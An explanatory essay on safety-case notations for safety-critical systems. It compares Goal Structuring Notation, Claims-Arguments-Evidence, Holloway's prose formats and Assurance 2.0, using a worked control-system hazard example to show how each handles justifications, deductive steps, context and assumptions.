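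### A standard that its users maintain

GSN's users also own its definition, in effect. Academics and companies agreed on Version 1 between 2007 and 2011, and a York consultancy, Origin Consulting, published it on behalf of the contributors. Version 2 followed in January 2018 with clarifications and small corrections. Version 3, which the club published on 4 May 2021, made larger changes to patterns and modules. It also introduced a way to draw challenges to an argument, and assurance claim points, which link part of a case to a separate argument for confidence in it.

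The working group consists of practitioners who use GSN on major projects, researchers, tool vendors, and a liaison with the publishers of SACM, the common data model for assurance cases. Contributing organisations include BAE Systems, Thales, the Ministry of Defence and Adelard, the firm that developed CAE.

A safety case may have to last as long as the plant or aircraft it describes, and several companies may work on it with different tools. They all need the symbols to mean the same thing, and they shouldn't have to depend on one firm for the definition. The GSN standard is free to download, and its licence lets anyone adapt it if they credit the source and say what they changed. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) turns the standard into an ontology, a description of the notation's elements and relations that software can process. CAE has no such single reference if people use its name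 for three different methods, as described in the last section.

Users' experience has also improved the notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) explains that earlier versions confused a choice between goals with an optional goal, and used the word "module" for too many things. The group corrected both problems and made identifiers, previously optional, mandatory for every node.

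An open process gives users a way to get faults corrected, but it sets no deadline, and work by volunteers can be slow. In Version 3, SCSC admits that it has not clearly explained how the new extensions work together, and that two sections give different definitions of the same terms for challenges to an argument. It promised to deal with both problems in the next version, but more than five years later none seems to have appeared. Bueno Momčilović was still using Version 3 as the source for his ontology when he revised it in January 2026.

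### Crowded diagrams

An obvious objection to GSN is that all this context makes the picture hard to read. The control-system example has 14 nodes for the argument (eight goals, two strategies and four solutions) and another eight for context, assumptions and justifications, so more than a third of a small diagram is background. In a real case with hundreds of goals, the boxes at the sides could hide the hierarchy GSN is supposed to make clear.

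GSN's defenders can reply that much of the crowding comes from poor use. SCSC tells authors not to define terms that writer and reader already share. It also deliberately leaves "safe" undefined in the top goal, because the argument below explains what safe means for this system. A context node that refers to a document needs only a short phrase such as "Tolerability targets (Ref Z)", with no summary. Context also applies to everything below it, so C2 appears once and serves all eight goals. A CAE author who puts definitions in the text of the claims has fewer boxes but longer sentences, and may have to repeat a definition or trust the reader to remember it. For repetitive arguments, SCSC recommends replacing many near-identical branches with a template and a table, partly because the full drawing can be distracting.

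The reply is convincing for background that many claims share, such as the definition of the system. It is weaker for a term that occurs in only one goal, where a few extra words would take less space than another box. Because goals inherit context, someone who opens a long case at G5 also has to find every context that applies from above, perhaps several pages back, and overlooking one can matter as much as the eight-hour day did in the fault tree. SCSC allows a single reference to the list in a module's interface to replace many context nodes in a contract. This makes the diagram easier to read, but the reader has to look up the list to find out what the claim covers.

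## The case for prose, and CAE's roots in written safety cases

Habli and Kelly (2007) note in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* that engineers typically embed GSN and CAE diagrams in written documents such as a Safety Case Report. A reviewer who finds a GSN diagram too crowded can therefore usually read the document as well. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) calls such a diagram a "visual index" into the reasoning and evidence. If that is right, the written argument is the real safety case, and some authors could do without the diagram. Holloway, who has designed several written formats at NASA, expects text to become the main way to write and analyse safety cases, with diagrams in a supporting role. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends drawing GSN or claim trees early in a project, but says a safety case that uses another approach is not necessarily inferior.

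### How far CAE began as text

People sometimes describe CAE as the textual tradition and GSN as the graphical one, and Adelard's early publications partly support this. The firm published a safety case manual, ASCAD, in 1998, and *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) outlined the same approach. The paper describes a safety case as one or more documents that change over the life of the system. It lists ten items for the safety case to contain, from a description of the environment to the references, and none of them requires a diagram. The arguments go in the parts about the planned implementation and the subsystems, with at least one argument for each safety requirement.

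Bishop and Bloomfield also present their example arguments in a table with columns for the attribute, the design features, the assumptions and evidence, the requirements on subsystems, and the claim. The row on response time resembles the 10 ms example used earlier for CAE blocks. The design bounds the total time, and the author assumes that the subsystems can keep to their time budgets and claims that the design can meet its target. The table has no column for why the budgets add up to the target, so an author could overlook the same conditions as in that example.

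But Adelard was also drawing arguments almost from the start. One drawing in the same paper shows evidence and a sub-claim in boxes, connected to a claim through inference rules. Another shows two independent arguments for the same claim, which can then survive a flaw in one of them. These are illustrations, without rules about which boxes may connect. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) lists CAE beside GSN as a way to present claims graphically, and cites the 1998 manual as the source for CAE. Adelard's datasheet for its ASCE tool likewise summarises an "ASCAD 2.0 graphical notation".

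Later diagrams mainly made the elements more distinct. In 1998 "evidence" could mean a fact, an assumption or a sub-claim, and "inference" was a fourth element alongside claim, evidence and argument. Bishop and colleagues had dropped inference by 2004, but their definition of evidence still included assumptions and sub-claims. Today an item of evidence is a pointer to a record, and the CAE blocks add side-claims and rules for connecting nodes. Diagrams also made it easier to get from a claim to its evidence. In 1998 Bishop and Bloomfield planned to use links between documents in a web browser for this, and ASCE now provides links from the nodes of a diagram.

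Even so, Adelard still prefers prose. Bloomfield and Bishop wrote in 2010 that context and assumptions are often complicated and "best captured in narrative", and that a purely graphical version would be "simplistic and verbose". In their view, CAE lets an author explain things in text while keeping the overall structure. Rushby similarly writes that the text accompanying a CAE argument step may be quite long, while a GSN diagram might convey the main thrust of an argument by itself.

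"Textual tradition" therefore overstates the difference, since engineers also draw CAE diagrams and GSN cases come with reports. The notations still differ in where authors are encouraged to put their explanations. In CAE, authors can attach them to the argument node, while in GSN they are encouraged to keep the text in each node short and refer the reader to other nodes or documents for the rest.

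### One argument in five written forms

Holloway wrote his 2008 paper for people who, like him, find diagrams confusing or unappealing. He took a GSN diagram of the control-system argument, slightly different from the one in the GSN standard, and rewrote it in five ways. The table shows the resulting versions of the claim about hazard H2.

| Format | What the author writes about H2 |
|---|---|
| Normal prose | A sentence explaining that the fault tree result is below the limit for a catastrophic hazard |
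| Structured prose | Similar sentences, with the words "claim", "evidence" and "justification" marked |
| Outline | Three indented entries: Claim 1.1.2, Justification 1.1.2 and Evidence 1.1.2 |
| Mathematical proof | Three numbered statements (the probability, the permitted limit and the conclusion), each with a reason beside it |
| LISP style | Short names inside nested brackets, as in the programming language LISP |

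The proof format is the most revealing. In the GSN diagram, G7 is only the claim that the primary protection system was developed to level 4. Holloway's proof has three lines for the same step: the hazards of the primary system require level 4, the developers worked to level 4, and so the level is appropriate. The diagram omits the first line, which is the claim a reviewer most needs to question. Holloway supports it only by citing the guidelines and the list of hazards, so the reviewer still has to check both, but knows what to check.

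He made two changes to the kind of proof that students write in geometry. He wrote "establish" instead of "prove", because safety arguments rarely make their conclusions certain. He also let a line refer to something established further down, so that the main claim could come first.

The LISP version handles context neatly because a context applies to everything inside its brackets. Holloway put the list of hazards around both branches of the argument and the tolerability targets around the hazard branch only. The outline has to repeat the list in the second branch and note that it is the same one. But brackets are harder to match by eye than lines in a diagram, and the format would probably suit software better than it would suit most reviewers.

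The normal prose version is the easiest of the five to read, but it contains a slip that Holloway and his readers could easily miss. The first paragraph claims that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". The second restates this as "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", which would be true of any hazard on the list. The intended meaning is obvious here, but in a longer document a claim may reappear many pages later in slightly different words, and the difference may matter. A GSN diagram states G2 once, and everything that supports it connects to that statement.

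Holloway did not test any of the formats on readers. He thought a fair experiment would be very hard to design, because it would have to separate how easily people write an argument from how easily they understand, check and maintain it. It would also have to account for some readers preferring pictures and others preferring words. Researchers have since run some experiments on parts of this question. Heavner and Holloway (2017) added two more formats, one arranged as a monograph and the other as a table, which give authors more freedom to add detail.

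### Written steps with labelled parts

Prose can be broken into parts. When Rushby rewrote the control-system example, he divided each step into a claim, assumptions, premises and a justification. The step about hazards, slightly condensed, looks like this.

- Claim: all hazards have been eliminated or adequately mitigated.
- Assumption: H1, H2 and H3 are the only system hazards, and the worst-case severities of H2 and H3 are as stated.
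- Premises:
  - H1 has been eliminated.
  - The probability of H2 is below one in a million per year.
  - The probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year.
- Justification: the argument takes each hazard in turn, and the regulations of the field show why these probabilities are low enough for hazards of this severity.

This has the same content as a CAE block, with the assumption in place of the side-claim. A reviewer can see at once if the author has left the justification empty. The connections to other steps are harder to see, because each premise is the claim of another step elsewhere in the text, and the reader has to find that step by its wording or number.

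Holloway's Friendly Argument Notation (FAN) turns a step of this kind into something close to a sentence. It appeared in 2020 and changed in Holloway (2023), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*. Fixed phrases mark the parts of each step. Here is the claim about H2, using the figure of 1 in 2 million from the earlier fault tree calculation:

```
Believing
    The probability of H2 is low enough for a catastrophic hazard
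is justified by applying
    a comparison of the calculated probability with the permitted limit
to these premises
    The fault tree analysis gives H2 a probability of
      1 in 2 million per year
    The limit for a catastrophic hazard is 1 in a million per year
unless
    A single fault can disable both parts at once
```

The last part is for defeaters, such as a fault in a shared power supply that could disable both components. If that fault had a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, H2 would be at least a hundred times more likely than the limit allows, even though the two premises would still be true as written. The original *Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* paper claims room for counter-arguments as one of the format's advantages over existing notations.

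FAN is also stricter than GSN about evidence. Every premise must be a statement that can be true or false, so the author has to write down what a document shows and can't just cite "the test results report". A GSN solution only names the document, and the reader has to work out what it is supposed to show.

Definitions also work differently. Once an author defines a term, it keeps that meaning throughout the document. This would prevent "software" from changing meaning unnoticed between G3 and the goals below it. The drawback is that an author who needs a term to mean something different in one branch, as GSN allows, has to invent a second term.

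A FAN author can choose between "is justified by" and "is required by". The second phrase marks a deductive step, the kind Assurance 2.0 prefers. The 2023 version also lets an author leave out the reasoning and go straight from the conclusion to the premises. Holloway made that change to give authors more flexibility, but the reasoning was the part of the format most like a CAE justification. Like plain CAE, text with labelled parts therefore doesn't guarantee that anybody explains a step.

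Holloway says that at least five organisations use FAN internally. Their work is confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it has gone.

### What prose gains and loses

The best argument for prose is that a full justification can be too long to fit in a diagram box. For the hazard step, it would have to discuss the regulations, the severity of each hazard and perhaps combinations of hazards, which could easily take several paragraphs. GSN's guidance rightly warns against the "essay in the box", but the justification still has to be written somewhere. If an author writes only "argument over each identified hazard", the diagram looks tidy but the reviewer isn't told why the step is justified.

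Prose also needs less training to read. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, worries that arguments in formal logic would exclude many of the people who may need to understand a safety argument, including certifiers, operators who change a procedure, engineers who modify the system, and staff who monitor safety in service. Diagrams are a much smaller obstacle, since GSN has only six core shapes, but a manager who sees one safety case a year may still not remember what a hollow arrowhead means. Writers of structured text also need some training. FAN has seven rules of form and five of meaning, though a reader can follow a FAN step without knowing them. Text also works with ordinary editors and version control, whereas Bishop and colleagues considered tools essential for a graphical approach.

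Holloway points to law and philosophy, where people have argued in prose for centuries and diagrams have never been popular. Some AI developers also argue for the safety of their models in prose reports. The comparison with law reasonably suggests that careful argument doesn't require a diagram, but it is weaker as an argument about safety cases because a safety case, unlike a court's opinion, has to change when the system does. If a supplier delivers version 5 of a protection system, somebody has to find every claim that relied on version 4.

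The main objection to prose is that it hides the structure of an argument. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, describe safety cases growing larger, more complex and more expensive as systems become more integrated and standards require more analysis. Holloway's prose version of the control-system argument takes up less than a page, so a reader can keep all of it in mind, which isn't possible with hundreds of claims. Holloway replies that prose can obscure an argument but doesn't have to, and that the clearest safety case in an earlier study he worked on was in prose. That example shows that a prose safety case can be clear, though its clarity may be due more to the author than to the format.

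Critics also say that gaps are hard to see in prose. This is true of ordinary paragraphs, because readers can overlook a missing reason when a sentence is fluent. "We know from the formal verification we conducted that H1 has been eliminated" sounds complete, but doesn't explain how the proof relates to the installed system. The GSN diagram has the same gap, though. A labelled space for the justification would expose the gap in prose or in a diagram, so for a single step, the labelled parts seem to matter more than drawing it.

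Diagrams have a clearer advantage when a problem involves several steps. The GSN diagram shows at a glance that the claims about H2 and H3 share one fault tree analysis. In Holloway's prose version, the reader has to notice that two paragraphs mention the same analysis. Searching for "fault tree" would find both mentions in this example, but not if one paragraph called it "the reliability study". FAN reduces the problem by letting writers label a statement and refer to it elsewhere, although the reader still has to follow the references.

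Rushby considers graphical presentation and support for browsing large cases highly desirable, but thinks it matters more that what the author writes has a precise meaning. This suggests keeping the full reasoning in text and using a diagram to navigate it. Teams that do this need to keep the two consistent. If an engineer corrects the probability of H2 in the report but not in the diagram, reviewers have two different safety cases and no obvious way to tell which is current. ASCE prevents some of these mismatches by storing a narrative with each node of a CAE or GSN diagram and generating the written report from the same file.

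## Whether every step must be stated and justified

Both CAE and GSN let an author state the reason for a step in prose. In the stricter versions of CAE, a step without a stated reason is unfinished, whereas in GSN it is still correct, and the author decides whether readers need an explanation.

### The strategy and the argument node

In GSN, the author makes an inference by drawing links between claims, and a strategy only describes that inference. As a test, SCSC says authors should be able to delete every strategy from a diagram without affecting the logic of the claims. If deleting a strategy would leave a gap, it was "load-bearing", meaning that the author had put a claim in it. SCSC adds that every step has an underlying strategy, whether or not the author draws one.

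In CAE, the inference goes in the argument node. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the node above an item of evidence as an argument that the evidence guarantees the claim. In a reasoning step, the node contains the argument that the sub-claims lead to the claim, and a note on it can mark the step as deductive or inductive. They say that in some early interpretations of assurance cases, the links showed only how the case divided into parts, not that the parts together established the claim.

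The difference shows when a reviewer objects to a step. Suppose a reviewer of the control-system example accepts G2 (about hazards) and G3 (about software development), but denies that together they make the system safe. In CAE, the reviewer can object to the argument node. In GSN, the step consists only of two links, which count as one indivisible inference, so the reviewer can't properly object to either one alone. SCSC's solution is to insert a strategy under G1 and challenge that. The reviewer has to add an element that is supposed to change nothing, then mark it as defeated if the challenge succeeds. This is awkward, and it suggests that a strategy does more than describe the inference.

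Assumptions and justifications also give authors a reason to include the strategy, because they mean different things on a strategy than on a goal. A justification on a strategy backs the reasoning, but on a goal it only explains why the goal is there or why the author worded it that way. So even if a strategy adds nothing to the inference, it is the only core element where an author can attach a reason for the inference. An assumption on a strategy must hold for the sub-goals to be enough, while an assumption on a goal is a condition for the claim itself. If A1, the assumption that all hazards have been identified, belongs to strategy S1, an author who deletes S1 has to move A1 to a goal, which changes its meaning.

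### Eight steps, two strategies

The control-system example has three reasoning steps and five evidential steps. The table lists any explanation the GSN diagram includes for each step.

| Step | Explanation in the diagram |
|---|---|
| G2 and G3 support G1 (the system is safe) | None |
| G4, G5 and G6 support G2 (hazards) | S1: argument over each identified hazard |
| G7 and G8 support G3 (software) | S2: argument over the allocated levels |
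| Formal verification supports G4 | None |
| Fault tree analysis supports G5 | None |
| Fault tree analysis supports G6 | None |
| Process evidence supports G7 | None |
| Process evidence supports G8 | None |

The two strategies show how the author divided the claim but give no reason to think the division is adequate. The diagram's only justification, J1, belongs to the software branch. If J1 is attached to S2, it would support the step from G7 and G8 to G3. If it is attached to G3, it would explain only why that goal is included or worded as it is. Either way, it only asserts that the apportionment of integrity levels is correct and complete.

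SCSC's separate illustration of a justification is better. It supports a strategy about integrity levels by stating that a named standard for the field permits the approach, which a reviewer can look up. None of the eight steps in the control-system example has a reason that a reviewer could check this way. That example is a small one for teaching, and a real case should explain more, but it breaks no rule of GSN.

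### Why the evidence is enough

Five of the eight steps lead from evidence to a goal, and these are the hardest to explain in GSN. CAE has a block for them, evidence incorporation, in which the author records a judgement that the evidence shows the claim is true. GSN doesn't allow a link from a strategy to a solution, so the author can't explain these steps in a strategy, which leaves three other places for the explanation.

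The first is a justification on the goal above the evidence, although SCSC defines such a justification as a reason for the goal's inclusion or wording. The second is an assurance claim point, a mark on the link that refers the reader to a separate argument. The third is an extra goal. When authors need to make a claim about how a solution supports a goal, SCSC tells them to write that claim as a separate goal.

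For hazard H1, the extra goal would be the claim about the software model that CAE's substitution step also needs. The author can then put a strategy between this goal and G4, with a justification explaining why the installed software matches the model. But the GSN diagram was already correct without these additions, so the author has to think of making them.

Even specialists can overlook SCSC's current rule against putting a strategy between a goal and its solution. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Jessica Kelly and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing this to explain an evidential step, and most readers would look for the explanation there.

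### When readers supply the reason themselves

Rushby complains that parts of both notations have no defined meaning, or get their meaning from whichever tool the author uses. He thinks it critical that the writers and users of a sub-claim interpret it the same way. A step without a stated reason makes this harder, because each reader may assume a different reason.

Because the space under G1 is empty, readers can accept the step without discovering that they have assumed different arguments for it. One reader may assume that software is a separate source of hazards, which G3 covers. Another may assume, as Rushby did, that the software matters because it helps to control H2 and H3. A third may think that G3 is there because the regulator requires integrity levels.

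The three readers would discover their disagreement if, for example, the supplier could show only level 3 for the primary protection system, where G7 claims level 4. The first reader would think that a software hazard may be uncontrolled. The second would want to recalculate the probability of H2, and the third would ask whether the regulator will grant an exemption. If the original author had left the company, they couldn't tell from the diagram who was right.

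SCSC replies that obvious steps don't need to be drawn. Authors should add strategies wherever the inference would otherwise be unclear, and must understand their own strategy even if they don't draw it. Reviewers should look for "leaps of faith" and can demand an explanation before criticising the reasoning.

SCSC's example of such a leap is an argument that a factory press is acceptably safe because a safety cage surrounds its motor, clutch and drive belts. Readers can't see how the cage relates to the safety of the whole press. SCSC repairs the argument by adding a strategy that takes each operating hazard in turn, and a goal that the press is sufficiently protected against trapping operators' hands in its drive machinery. The cage supports that goal. Each step is now short enough for readers to follow without being told why it works.

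This is a good way to fix a long step. But the step under G1 is already short, and readers can still understand it in different ways. It would be better to leave out a reason only when different readers would all supply the same one. The author can't easily judge this, because they already know the intended reason. When SCSC picks something in this diagram for reviewers to question, it picks the integrity levels, not the step under G1.

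McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, take a position between the two schools. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other industrial systems, and use a slightly modified GSN. They treat a strategy as a choice among options, such as laboratory testing, simulation or expert opinion. Because the validity of that choice is "hardly obvious", they say the author should attach a justification to it. Without one, the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined".

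In their experience, though, assurance cases in industry easily become too rigorous and fill up with detail that isn't part of the argument. They therefore recommend relying on established methods and explaining only why a method suits the case at hand. In the control-system example, the justification for using a fault tree would need to explain why this analysis, with its assumptions about independent failures, is acceptable for H2, but not how fault trees work. That may take two sentences, which seems reasonable for a step in the argument about a catastrophic hazard.

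Plain CAE doesn't solve the problem, because a writer can leave out the argument node or give it a label that explains no more than S1 does. A rule requiring a written reason, and a reviewer who enforces it, protect the reader. Plain CAE lacks the kind of rule that McGeorge and Glomsrud have in GSN.

### Whether a step has to be deductive

Assurance 2.0 demands more than a reason. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be "as deductive as possible", so that the claim must be true if everything supporting it is. Most safety arguments don't meet this standard. Graydon gives a typical example:

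- The developers searched for hazards adequately.
- They have dealt acceptably with every hazard they identified.
- Therefore they have dealt acceptably with all hazards.

If a hazard that nobody had identified caused an accident, the conclusion would be false even though both premises were true. Changing the first premise to "the developers have identified all hazards" makes the step deductive. But the new premise needs support, and the evidence for it is the same adequate search. Graydon says the change would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

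He is right that the total doubt stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that searches of this quality miss a hazard one time in 20, that nobody controls a missed hazard, and that the second premise is certain. In the inductive version, the premises are true, but the step to the conclusion fails one time in 20. In the deductive version, the step never fails, but the first premise is false one time in 20. The conclusion is 95% likely in both versions.

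Moving the doubt into a side-claim can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that with deductive steps, doubts "have nowhere to hide". The side-claim "the developers have identified all hazards" appears in the diagram and needs its own support. A reviewer can ask who searched for hazards, what method they used and whether similar plants have had accidents of other kinds. A good reviewer would ask the same questions about the inductive version, but nothing in that diagram prompts them.

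Checking whether a step is deductive can also show that the doubt is somewhere unexpected. Taken literally, G2 is only about *identified* hazards. If only H1, H2 and H3 have been identified and their probabilities meet the tolerability targets, G2 is true even if the list is incomplete. An unidentified hazard matters one level up, in the step from G2 to G1, because a system with such a hazard may not be safe. That step has nothing written beside it. Rushby's rewritten G2 covers all hazards, so the completeness of the list becomes a condition of the hazard step, where his side-claim deals with it.

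Stating a side-claim helps less when nobody can support it. Suppose an author wants to show that the primary protection software fails rarely enough to control H2, and the only evidence is that the developers worked to level 4. A deductive step would need a side-claim such as "software developed to level 4 fails less than once in so many years". With the side-claim stated, reviewers can see exactly what the case depends on, but they still can't easily check whether it is true, because engineers can't readily measure such low failure rates.

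An author can also make any step deductive by adding the premise "if the sub-claims are true, the claim is true", but this only restates the step. Graydon gives an example in symbols, a rule that software meets its deadlines if the developers have reviewed the code and the unit tests have passed. The conclusion follows from the rule, but code can pass both checks and still run too slowly. Bloomfield and Rushby's placeholder side-claim is a premise of this kind, added deliberately and openly left unsupported. Moving the doubt into a side-claim therefore helps only if the side-claim is more specific than the step it repairs and someone can investigate it separately. A side-claim that the hazard list is complete meets both conditions.

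SCSC's definition of GSN, in the binding part of the standard, sounds as strict as Assurance 2.0. An author who links G1 to G2 and G3 asserts that the truth of G2 and G3 is "sufficient to establish" G1, and SCSC defines the link from a goal to its evidence in similar terms. But SCSC's guidance for reviewers, in an advisory part, describes assurance arguments as "generally inductive", with only the *probable* truth of the premises passing to the conclusion. The definition and the guidance are probably compatible if the author asserts that the support is enough and the reviewer decides how far to believe it. Still, a reader who knows only the definition could reasonably expect every GSN step to be deductive.

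SCSC also thinks the search for deductive steps can go too far. Its example is the argument that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. The inference fails if the road is private. An author could add that the road is public, but another reviewer may then object that the vehicle could be an ambulance on an emergency call. SCSC says that, in theory, someone can always find another exception to an inductive step, and it warns reviewers not to chase "an unattainable deductive argument".

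Bloomfield and Rushby could answer with one side-claim that no exemption applies. This works well for speed limits, because a lawyer can look up the exemptions. There is no complete list of what could go wrong with a new kind of control system, so the side-claim would depend on how well somebody had searched, and Graydon's objection would still apply.

Rushby's best reason for preferring deductive steps may be practical. In 2015 he accepted that assurance cases are inductive, but found no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing inductive arguments. A reviewer can test a deductive step logically, by looking for a situation in which everything below the claim is true but the claim is false. By 2020 he and Bloomfield were recommending deductive steps throughout a finished case. They still accept inductive steps early in development, and later ones if the author acknowledges the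 gap and gives it special attention. They don't expect certainty, because the premises of a safety case are only plausible, and a deductive step can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises.

### What a check of the logic can't find

Deductive arguments are attractive partly because software can check them. Graydon doubted the value of this in a paper that distinguishes three things people call formal: fixed rules for connecting the elements, symbols in place of ordinary language, and deductive reasoning. GSN already has fixed rules. Assurance 2.0 asks for deductive reasoning but lets authors write it in English, so objections to symbols don't directly apply to it.

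Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising assurance or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none of the 20 had substantial evidence of any benefit. According to Graydon, only Rushby openly acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed experiments. The survey predates Assurance 2.0, so it can't show whether that method works.

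A logic program cannot detect when a word changes its meaning within an argument. Graydon gives such a program three statements: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and if a kind of thing is next to something, so is each member of that kind. The program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Every step follows the rules, but people notice at once that "bank" means a financial institution in the first statement and the side of a river in the second. The word "software" could change its meaning in the same way between G3 and the goals below it.

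Mistakes of this sort seem to be more common than mistakes in logical form. Graydon cites a review by Greenwell and colleagues, who found 45 errors of seven kinds in three real safety arguments. In the largest group, 16 errors, the argument gave reasons that were inappropriate to the claim. Ten more were misuses of language. None of the seven kinds was strictly a fault of logical form, so a proof checker alone could have missed all 45 errors.

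The same figures give some support for using side-claims, though Graydon doesn't use them for that. Four errors were hasty generalisations from some members of a set to all of them, and two wrongly assumed that a whole has the properties of its parts. The side-claim of a decomposition concerns both kinds of inference. A rule that authors must justify every step might also have exposed some of the 16 inappropriate reasons. However, three arguments are a very small sample, and the rule wouldn't stop authors from giving bad reasons that they believe.

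Graydon also objects to dividing the review so that software checks the logic and people check only the premises. A premise about how long a task takes may look fine, but if the measurement assumed that nothing interrupts the task, the reviewer has to see how the argument uses the figure to know whether that matters. The same risk arises if different people review a side-claim and the step it supports. A specialist might confirm that the hazard list is complete for normal operation without knowing that the step also covers maintenance, so somebody still has to read the two together.

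### Assurance claim points

GSN has its own way to supply missing reasons, the assurance claim point, which Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon described in 2011. The author marks a link with a small black square and an identifier, such as ACP1. The identifier refers to a separate "confidence argument" that gives the reasons to trust that link. This argument may be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a goal in another module.

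The position of the square tells the reader what the confidence argument is about. Here is how an author might use it in the control-system example:

- On the inference under G1, ACP1 would lead to the reasons why G2 and G3 together are enough. It has to cover both links, because they form a single inference.
- On the link from G4 to the formal verification, ACP2 would lead to the reasons why the proof shows that H1 has been eliminated.
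- On the link from S1 to a hazard list, ACP3 would lead to the reasons for using this list, including any evidence that it is complete.
- On the fault tree solution itself, ACP4 would lead to the reasons for trusting the document, such as the competence of the analysts.

This keeps the main diagram clear. A manager can follow the argument about hazards without reading about the analysts' qualifications, and an assessor can use the squares to find more detail. It also provides a place to explain the five evidential steps, which cannot be explained with a strategy.

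The objection is that using these squares confuses a reason with a measure of confidence. Rushby distinguishes the claims that establish a conclusion from "confidence claims", which strengthen an inductive step without changing its character. His example is from DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, under which high-level requirements should be verifiable. Verifiability makes it more likely that reviewers could properly check whether the requirements match what the aircraft needs, but it doesn't show that they match.

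By this distinction, ACP2 and ACP4 contain different kinds of material. ACP2 has to explain why the model in the proof matches the installed software, which is part of the argument for safety. ACP4 covers the analysts' competence, which only affects how far to trust their result. GSN marks both with the same black square and puts both in a confidence argument. A reader who reads only the main diagram may therefore think the argument for safety is complete, although an essential part of it is in the confidence argument.

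McGeorge and Glomsrud go further, saying that an author who justifies each strategy doesn't need a separate confidence argument. They argue that if readers have justified confidence in the justification and in every premise, confidence in the conclusion follows. That works for full confidence, but small doubts accumulate from step to step. Herd and colleagues show this with subjective logic, a form of probability in which belief, disbelief and uncertainty sum to 1. They assigned a belief of 0.95 to every conclusion in a small GSN argument, given that its support was true. Even with complete belief in the evidence, belief in the top goal was only 0.86, and the other 0.14 was uncertainty from the steps themselves.

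The numbers are illustrative, but confidence does fall over any long argument with inductive steps. A written justification gives the reason for one step, but doesn't show how much doubt has built up by the top claim. Some overall judgement of confidence is therefore still necessary, whether or not the author records it at assurance claim points. Calculating it is demanding. Herd and colleagues' method requires judging, for each step, how credible the conclusion is if its support is true and how credible it is if the support is false. The control-system example has eight steps, so it would need 16 of these judgements, plus any for its assumption and the evidence itself.

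## What else each notation makes easy to omit

An author can justify every step of an argument and still leave out something it depends on. The system description may not match the equipment in the plant, a condition may have no support, part of the work may be unfinished, or the author may know of contrary evidence and not mention it. CAE and GSN differ in which of these problems they prompt authors to record.

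### Which control system?

Plain CAE has no equivalent of GSN's context element, so definitions go in the text of the claims. An author can easily forget them, because "the control system is acceptably safe" looks like a complete claim even if nobody has specified the system's version or the plant it runs in. A reviewer of a CAE diagram should ask for both.

A GSN author is more likely to supply a definition, but readers may disagree about what it does. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) found three things the author might mean by C2, the node labelled "Control System Definition" attached to the top goal in the control-system example.

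Suppose the definition describes a version of the system in which the two components behind hazard H2 have separate power supplies, but the plant has a later version in which they share one.

| What the author means by C2 | What follows in this example |
|---|---|
| The system in operation matches the definition | C2 is false, so the argument has a false premise. Somebody should have compared the definition with the plant |
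| The definition identifies the system that the argument is about | C2 can't be true or false. The argument may be sound, but it is about a system that the plant doesn't have |
| The definition is a document where readers can find details | The effect on the argument is unclear, because it depends on what each reader looks up |

In the earlier example, a fault in a shared supply made H2 at least a hundred times more likely than its limit allows. Here, if the author means C2 only to identify the system, the author leaves the plant's manager to check that the equipment matches the definition. If the manager reads C2 as a claim that it matches, the manager thinks the author has already checked, and neither looks at the power supply. The fault tree doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is correct for the version in the definition.

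Graydon rejected the first meaning because the GSN standard tells authors not to use context nodes for information meant to support a claim. He considered the other two plausible. The second suits C2, while the third suits C1, the operating role, because the top goal doesn't mention a role that would need defining. Drawing on discussions with Kelly, he added a fourth possibility, that lower goals inherit only the reader's clearer understanding of "control system". In that case, a paragraph about power supplies deep inside the definition might have no bearing on the fault tree.

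Hawkins and colleagues' use of context fits the first meaning. In their insulin pump example, the pump's design document is context for the claim that the pump is safe. A separate confidence argument addresses whether patients might alter the pump, in which case the document would no longer describe it. Graydon concludes that attaching context in this method amounts to claiming both that the document is what its label suggests and that it has every property the argument depends on.

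He was writing about Version 1 of the standard. In Version 3, SCSC kept the rule against using context as support but also included the insulin pump example, so authors can still find backing for either view.

One remedy is to make context a pure definition, as a draft addition to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) does, crediting Graydon's paper for the idea. The safety case author names a phrase and states how to interpret it. In OMG's example, "routine" use of the pump means use in compliance with its user guide. The author may not define a phrase in terms of itself or give it two meanings at the same element. C2 would then become something like "'control system' means the equipment in issue 4 of the drawings", and the author would need a separate claim that the plant contains that equipment.

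However, the draft lets an author leave out the interpretation and only refer to a document, which allows the third meaning again. Whatever the rules, a reviewer of a GSN diagram should ask who compared the description with the real equipment, and which goal states that the two match.

SCSC also warns against putting the wrong things in context nodes. In its example, the goal is a failure rate below one in a million per year, the same limit as in H2. One author attaches the system's fault tree as context, although it is evidence for the goal. Another attaches the statement that the system has no common mode failures, in which one cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables several parts. SCSC would redraw that statement as an assumption, which is more accurate but still doesn't require the author to support it.

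### Conditions without support

A GSN assumption is unsupported by definition, while a CAE side-claim needs support. This difference matters most for conditions such as A1, "all hazards have been identified", on which the whole hazard branch depends.

In GSN, the author can write A1 in an oval and leave it unsupported, but in CAE the author has to put support beneath it. Rushby's version cites the hazard analysis, which also produced the list of hazards. An analysis is weak evidence that its own list is complete, and a second team's search or the accident records of similar plants would be better. CAE doesn't supply that better evidence, but it lets the reviewer see how little the author has, which the GSN oval doesn't.

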